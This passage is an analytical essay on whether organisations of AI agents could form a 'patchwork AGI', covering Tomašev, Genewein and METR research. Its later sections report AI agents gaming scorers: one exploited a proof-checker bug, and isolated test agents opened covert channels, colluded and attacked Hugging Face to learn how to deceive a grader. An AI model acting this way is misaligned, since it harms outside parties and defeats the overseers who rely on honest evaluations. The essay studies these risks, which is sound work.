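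Alexander also rejects the idea that Silicon Valley invented the fear of AI out of guilt about its own conduct. Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky had developed the argument before technology billionaires took it up. Even if the billionaires had thought of it first, their motives would not settle whether it was right. Similarly, many Hollywood celebrities warn about climate change, and the film industry's record of sexual harassment is not evidence about whether the climate is warming.

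Häggström reached the same conclusion in a blog post, *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018). As he reads the essay, Chiang reasons that capitalism exists and superintelligent AI does not, so only capitalism is a real danger. Häggström calls this a non sequitur. Something that does not exist yet can still become dangerous, as the atomic bomb did after 1935.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only as a way to look at it. They are right about most of the essay, and Chiang's complaints about monopoly and advertising do not depend on any view of AI. But he also says that the fear of AI may not reflect a real threat, and the comparison does not support that. His remark about insight is closer to a proper argument. It resembles Müller and Cannon's claim that a mind clever enough to be dangerous could question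 its own goals. Häggström's answer to them applies here too, since a machine could ask whether covering the planet with strawberry fields was a good idea and decide, by its own standard, that it was.

Arbital calls the claim that corporations are the real danger "derailing", or changing the subject, unless the speaker has first argued that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently unlikely. That charge fits the passages in which Chiang dismisses AI risk, but it would be unfair to apply it to everyone who mentions corporations in this debate. Arbital also warns against arguing that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations just because corporations are familiar. Grace does not argue that; she asks how the two differ. Arbital's list of differences includes a machine's greater speed and its ability to copy itself and rewrite its own thinking. Each item is a prediction about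 AI that could be wrong.

Chiang's worry about corporations may strengthen the case for AI risk. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that companies that care mostly about money are the most likely to build a dangerously capable AI. If such companies are as bad at stopping to reconsider as Chiang believes, they are unlikely to notice that a profitable system has become unsafe and switch it off.

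## What changes when an organisation's members are AI systems?

Human staff limit what a company can do because they think slowly, look after their own careers and sometimes refuse orders. They also supply its general intelligence. An organisation of AI systems might escape some of these limits, and might be generally intelligent even if none of its members were.

### How narrower agents could add up to general intelligence

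People who discuss AGI usually imagine a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes another possibility, patchwork AGI, in which many AI agents that each fall short of AGI divide up work so well that the group reaches general ability. The researcher Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many AI services with limited tasks than from one all-purpose agent.

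Their example is a report on a company's finances.

1. Agent A, the coordinator, receives the request and divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and profit from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures.
5. Agent A combines the results into a report.

If B cannot analyse figures and D cannot search, neither can write the report alone, but the group can. The group can also fail at more points. If each of the five steps is right 90% of the time and any error spoils the report, the report is right only 59% of the time. Checks that corrected half of the errors at every step would raise this to 77%.

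A patchwork of AI agents would count as AGI only if it could do most of the cognitive tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones, so gaining one new ability is not enough. To do an unfamiliar task, the agents would have to break it down in a new way or find another agent with the missing skill.

An organisation of AI agents needs members with different skills. Developers already produce such agents by giving a model instructions and tools for one field, which can make it worse at other things. The agents also need a common way to communicate, which two technical standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, now provide. They also need a way to find each other, such as a coordinator, a directory or a market where agents buy one another's help.

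Cost will affect how quickly networks of AI agents grow. Tomašev and colleagues think that the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will often prefer cheaper specialised models. But connecting those models to a company's work also costs money. Electricity and computers took years to raise productivity because companies had to reorganise first, and AI agents might take years for the same reason.

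A single general system might still arrive before any patchwork does. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models had time horizons of less than three hours on software tasks, but newer models have far longer time horizons. A current model with the right tools can search, read filings and run code, so it could attempt the whole financial report alone. The argument about cost holds up better, because a group of specialists could be cheaper than an AGI even if an AGI already existed.

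If a patchwork AGI appeared, it would be better evidence than any company is that general intelligence can exist outside a human mind, because its general ability would appear first in the group and not in its members.

Tomašev and colleagues would still call the group a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, even if it included people, provided they did only narrow or physical jobs while the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. Someone whose only job was to photograph a building or collect a parcel might not know what the group was doing, and so have no reason to refuse.

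### Why testing each agent could miss it

A company that builds a single powerful model can test it before release and hold it back if it is dangerous. A patchwork AGI might never go through such a test, because nobody would have to decide to build one. It could develop gradually as agents gained skills, or suddenly when someone introduced a better coordinator. In the second case, the other agents would not have changed since they passed their tests.

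Suppose a dangerous project needs four skills, and each of 100 agents has only one of them. All 100 will fail if tested individually on the whole project, even though the right four could complete it together. Testing groups would reveal this ability, but 100 agents can form 4,950 pairs and 3,921,225 groups of four.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the whole network instead. Researchers could track the hardest tasks that groups complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. There might be no clear moment when the network became an AGI, so a steady rise in these measures could matter more than any single threshold.

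One proposal is for agents to trade with one another in markets separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, with people checking the outputs. This would limit the damage if agents that each seemed safe alone behaved badly as a group. It would also make the agents less useful, since much of the work businesses want from them involves real customers and real money. Competition could therefore push companies to remove the barriers.

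### Which human limits would remain?

An AI organisation could expand much faster than a human one. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. An organisation with one good AI researcher could run about 20 copies within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Each copy would start with everything the original had learned, but 20 copies would need roughly 20 times as much computing.

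Communication would be easier too. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every member of staff, which would reduce the need for layers of managers. Copies of the same model could directly share what they learned, so one copy's experience with a difficult customer could improve the work of all the others. Someone would still have to decide which information mattered, since a thousand agents each sending ten reports a day would produce 10,000 daily.

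Adding copies of an AI system does little to speed up serial tasks, as Amdahl's law shows, but faster thinking does speed them up. In the earlier example, 1,000 people needed about 20 days for a job that was one-fifth serial. A thousand AI workers who each worked ten times as fast would need about two days, unless they had to wait for something outside their control, such as a clinical trial or a delivery.

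An organisation made up of copies of one AI model might still have divided loyalties. The copies have no families or careers to protect, and they might share the same final goals, but they can have different instructions. If a company tells one copy to cut costs and another to win customers, they may disagree about discounts just as two human departments would.

An organisation that plans a crime could be much less likely to meet resistance from its members if they are AI systems. Suppose that each of a company's 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of reporting a crime that the company is planning. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99.9%. If the staff are 1,000 copies of one AI system that always make the same decision, the chance is 1%.

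In practice, copies of an AI system do not always make the same decision. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others started doing the same. But several agents objected, tried to alert the conference's organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought the objectors could have contained the cheating if those agents had been able to punish it or call in the people running the experiment.

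AI members of an organisation could refuse orders, but its owners would have more control over them than over human staff, because they could choose a model that rarely objected and use it in every post. If armies and governments did this, they would lose the check that comes from staff refusing orders. Gradual disempowerment is a danger because checks like this disappear.

### What could stop AI groups from improving?

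Genewein and colleagues think that groups of AI systems are one plausible route from AGI to superintelligence. Even if individual systems stopped improving at about the human level, developers could keep adding more of them. They conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms as well as from more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, developers could run about a thousand times as many copies after three years.

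But this growth could slow if developers ran short of money, chips or electricity. Governments might also limit AI development after a serious accident, although competition between countries would make such limits hard to maintain. Other possible obstacles on the paper's list include a shortage of good training data and some basic weakness in today's neural networks.

AI systems learn mainly from human concepts and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones, an obstacle that Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity, even if it had as much text as today's models. They suggest that a group of AI systems could still exceed human ability through numbers and speed. That seems right for work that uses existing ideas, but a million copies might still be unable to form a concept that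 no single copy can form.

Groups also need a reliable way to judge their own work. If a scoring system contains a fault, a group trying hard to raise its score may find the fault and exploit it. If each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent agents does so is about 63%. If the agents can communicate, an agent that finds the fault can tell the others, who can then exploit it too.

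### Are many AI systems better than one?

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that developers focus too much on building and testing single models. They expect major discoveries to come from groups of AI agents that approach problems in different ways, because human science has usually worked that way. They think AI agents benefit from working in such groups at least as much as people do, and face fewer of the difficulties of working together.

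Part of their case rests on a 2004 mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page that diverse groups can be expected to outperform groups of experts on sufficiently difficult problems. An example shows why differences can help. Two agents start at the left of the row 10, 20, 15, 12, 40, 60, 5 and look for the highest number. One sees only the next number, and the other sees only the number three places ahead. Each moves to the number it sees only if that number is higher than its current one.

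Working alone, the first agent stops at 20 and the second stops at 12. If each can continue from where the other stopped, they reach 60, whereas a thousand copies of the first agent would still stop at 20.

The agents in this example can easily tell that 40 is better than 20. Real problems are harder, because a good idea can look worse than a bad one for years. For decades, most researchers blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept investigating bacteria, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published decisive evidence that infection was the cause. Singer and Garzino Demo use this case to argue that diverse groups are less likely to settle on an answer too early.

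They also think a group can combine caution with boldness more easily than one agent can, because some members can stay close to the evidence while others pursue unlikely ideas. This is their answer to critics who say AI cannot make real discoveries because it learns from the past. Those critics argue that an AI trained on late nineteenth-century evidence would have concluded that powered flight, which the Wright brothers later achieved, was impossible.

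This is a good argument for diverse groups, but most current AI groups are not very diverse. According to Genewein and colleagues, the agents in these groups are often specialised only superficially, such as by giving the same general model different instructions, and the groups' gains often come from working in parallel. It is unclear how much near-identical agents can improve each other's ideas, as opposed to finishing more work.

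Genewein and colleagues cite research on the trade-off between speed and the total amount of computing when agents are added. This trade-off depends on how far a task can run in parallel and how the group is organised. For example, 50 agents could write 50 separate one-hour reports in about an hour. But for a serial task with ten one-minute steps, one agent would need 10 minutes, while ten agents doing one step each would need 28 minutes if every handover took two minutes.

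### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had its own task and should have been unable to contact the others, but some found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

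Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They sought data held by Hugging Face to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. METR concluded that learning how to deceive the scorer was a more important motive than stealing answers. Greenblatt's (2026) summary likewise reports that it was the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning. Other motives included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining passwords or computing resources that the group could share.

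The agents probably didn't need the attack even to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to produce the answers they needed, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR believes that OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal OpenAI model, which may help explain why so many made the same mistake, though they had also read the same paper about the test.

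The agents cooperated in some ways that people would find difficult. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and more computing left to use. While this successor was active, it sent about 10% of the work assignments on the board. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from the successor, directly or through other agents.

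Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing left or already expected to fail, so those that took the risk often had little to lose. One agent that had proposed a risky experiment abandoned its own version shortly before finishing. It had estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling the agent's own result.

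The agents communicated quickly but still got confused. The message board became so crowded that agents set up separate mailboxes. Some agents duplicated others' work or interfered with it. One accidentally impersonated another, and several then began to sign their messages. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered.

The group's approaches also became much less varied once the attack looked promising. Until then, the agents had been trying several ways of deceiving the scorer. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. The attack helped them little with the scorer, so their convergence on it looks like the kind of early agreement that Singer and Garzino Demo think diversity can prevent.

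Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. The attack slowed on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same time for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### Did the agents have a goal as a group?

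Jørgensen and colleagues proposed a test under which a group counts as an agent if a single goal predicts its behaviour. The goal of getting impossible tasks past the scorer would predict much of what these agents did, including how they divided their work and their sudden attention to Hugging Face. It would not predict the conflicts between them, or the agent that put its own result first.

A proper test would also change the circumstances, for example by telling the agents that the scorer did not check their methods. Nobody knows what they would have done then. If they had submitted their answers and stopped, that would suggest that the attack was only a means to a better score. If they had continued, they must have been pursuing something else as well.

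The agents shared the group's goal, as members of the tobacco companies did, since each agent was trying to pass its own test. But people inside those companies chose to deceive the public, whereas no one at OpenAI asked for this attack. The incident is therefore better evidence than the tobacco companies that a group can pursue an end its human owners do not share. People had still set the original target, a good test score, so the agents' conduct also fits the earlier explanation based on a bad measure of success.

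It is also unclear why the agents helped one another. They may have cooperated because most of them faced the same problem. But an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have treated messages on the board as instructions. A habit of following other agents' requests would be dangerous, but it would not show that the agents valued the group's success for its own sake.

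METR's evidence also has limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that the agents' summaries may have been too charitable or have exaggerated how well the group worked together. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents involved in the attack would do something worse in other circumstances.

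The incident is only weak evidence for patchwork AGI. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have reached, but the group never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the period METR studied. Most of its members were copies of one model working in one field, not specialists whose different skills added up to general ability. The incident is much stronger evidence that AI agents can form a working organisation without anyone planning it. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.
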